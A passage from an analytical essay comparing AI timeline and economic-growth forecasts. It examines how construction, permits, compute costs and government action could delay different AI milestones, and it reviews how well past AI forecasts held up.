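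Construction affects the project's model through effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. The model's December 2025 version allowed for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, according to the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026).

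Such delays matter more for distant milestones. Suppose a milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and software efficiency and physical compute each grow 2.5-fold a year. If grid queues and labour shortages cut the growth of physical compute to twofold a year, a milestone one year away arrives about seven weeks late, and one fourteen years away arrives about two years late. The delays are longer if software progress depends on new hardware. Building permits hardly affect a forecast for 2027, because most of the campuses that will open that year are already under construction.

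An overall forecast has to account for what governments might do. The project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, although its authors are calling for one. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, should put the overall chance at 42%, which is below even odds although their view of the technology hasn't changed.

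The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it does happen. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

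The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Experts give a 75% chance that it happens by 2065 if it happens at all, so including that 20% moves the median to the late 2050s.

Experts also gave a 25% chance that this would happen in 2039 or earlier under the same condition, or about 20% overall. Lifland and colleagues give a higher chance of reaching a harder milestone twelve years sooner. Both questions leave out physical work, so a shortage of electricians can't be the main reason for the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and many panel members probably expected slower progress in the technology itself.

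The wording of the panel's question does allow gated inputs to affect the date in two ways. Even if AI could do the work, expensive compute could keep it above the cost limit. The question also requires AI to be on sale, so an export order like the one that took Fable 5 offline could delay the date.

### Full automation and economic growth

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviewed them together, reports these estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

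In their debate of 27 November, Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether AI could improve itself very rapidly on a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to greatly accelerate progress. He thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as the amount of data it needs to learn a skill, would then disappear fairly quickly.

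Gated inputs therefore matter much more on Erdil's view. If better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, AI companies have to keep adding chips and collecting data from real workplaces, both of which require people's work and permission. On Kokotajlo's view, one company could reach superintelligence in the data centres it already has, and the shortage of electricians would matter only afterwards. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion in 49% of runs, but that figure isn't a probability, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

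Erdil expects AI to be able to do physical work before long. He predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Such robots would still be far from able to wire a switchboard.

In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the whole economy built by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues. In GATE, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automation then raises output, which pays for more investment. Users choose the settings, so GATE gives a range of possible futures instead of one date.

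One of the model's settings makes rapid investment expensive. Suppose a country has 100 data centres, and the price of each new one rises in proportion to how many it builds that year. If building 10 in a year adds 10% to the price of each, building 100 doubles it. This describes electricians fairly well, because higher pay attracts more of them, but it describes permits poorly, because a county board can refuse at any price. A user who treats permits as an extra cost will therefore overestimate how much gets built wherever approvals are the limit.

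GATE also has a setting for how easily displaced workers move to the tasks that machines can't yet do. In the earlier example with 90% of tasks automated, this setting alone changed the ceiling on output tenfold.

Other forecasters expect much less growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues of 560 people, including economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Under moderate AI progress, respondents expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over five years. Even with rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects the insiders of promoting their own business.

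A forecast of 4% growth by 2030 doesn't contradict one of explosive growth in the 2040s. Five years is barely enough to plan and connect one generation of power plants, so even people who expect robots to build everything later could forecast low growth for 2030.

| What is being forecast | Forecast | Effect of gated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outdoes the best AI researchers (Lifland and colleagues) | Probably 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Small for construction, large if governments or companies halt development |
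| AI that can do all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Moderate if AI has to learn from data in real workplaces |
| AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at a limited cost (Forecasting Research Institute) | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 | Moderate, through the price of compute and limits on sale |
| Full automation (Erdil, in Patel) | Median 2040 | Large, because it includes physical work and needs more compute |
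| Economic growth over the next five years (Karger's survey, in Klement) | 4% a year or less, even with rapid AI progress | Large, because slow tasks anywhere hold back output |

### The assumptions behind the rest of the gap

Some disagreement remains even when forecasters answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecast ranges would therefore stay wide even if the experts came to agree.

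σ, the measure of how easily one kind of work replaces another, matters most to forecasts of growth, because a low value lets a few slow tasks hold back output. It has much less effect on forecasts of what AI can do, because an AI system can be the world's best researcher in an economy that is short of plumbers.

The speed of automation is probably a larger source of disagreement, and it separates the slow and explosive futures in Jones and Tonetti's model. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* reports that even two of the organisation's own researchers, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, differed by factors of two or three in their timelines for milestones such as sustained growth of 5% a year.

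Erdil and Barnett also discussed whether AI will change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of ordinary office and physical work. The answer depends partly on whether AI progress itself requires physical and legal tasks. If it does, slow permits delay the research itself; otherwise they delay only its use. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks the delay in use is large. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but told a conference in July that he sees no laboratory milestone that will suddenly put everybody out of work (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). Narayanan and Lifland could both be right about 2027 if a superhuman researcher appears inside one company while most people's jobs stay the same.

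Governments' behaviour is the hardest of these assumptions to model. A forecaster who expects competition with China to sweep rules aside will predict earlier dates for everything that depends on permits or sign-off. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Louisiana's regulator sped up approvals for gas plants and Utah let software renew prescriptions, but the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw models and New Mexico's next governor promised to halt new data centres. Competition seems to weaken federal rules more than local ones, since a county gains little if the United States stays ahead of China but has to put up with the noise from a data centre.

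### The record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

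The errors were smaller over shorter periods. For 2025 alone, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd traces some of these mistakes to misreading curves. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though at a steady rate of progress it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

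Building schedules, by contrast, tend to slip, because any step can run late but can seldom start before the previous one has finished. The five large campuses whose opening dates Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 all seem to have run late, by up to two to five months. Those delays are long for forecasts that looked only two to eight months ahead. An earlier analysis of a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including growth in compute.

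There is some evidence on the other side. A 2026 discussion on the blog Second Thoughts reports that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario and one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time. That score came mainly from measures such as benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Construction was therefore closer to the forecast than AI's usefulness to researchers. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

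Faster AI can also bring in more money for construction. AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts, and OpenAI's spending on compute sped up when Epoch AI's lead-time forecast implied it should slow. Todd's record is a reason to expect more demand for data centres than forecasters predict, but it is little help in predicting whether a substation will be ready on time.

The project's own dates have moved a lot. Its December 2025 model put AI that can replace a company's programmers in May 2031. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast puts a more demanding milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. Erdil, who said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that AI was about 30 years from doing all remote work, has also moved his dates earlier. These changes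 follow news about AI's abilities and have almost nothing to do with permits, so a forecaster who has revised a date for AI's abilities has no obvious reason to revise one that depends on permits.

Forecasts about jobs and the economy have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, predicted in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his two reasons for being wrong. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who never talked to patients. He said regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so in his account the demand for scans and the rest of the job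 mattered more than approval of the software.

Scored forecasts about law are much rarer. Todd's finding gives no reason to expect rules to loosen sooner than people think, and in New Mexico support for a moratorium on data centres grew much faster than lawmakers had expected.
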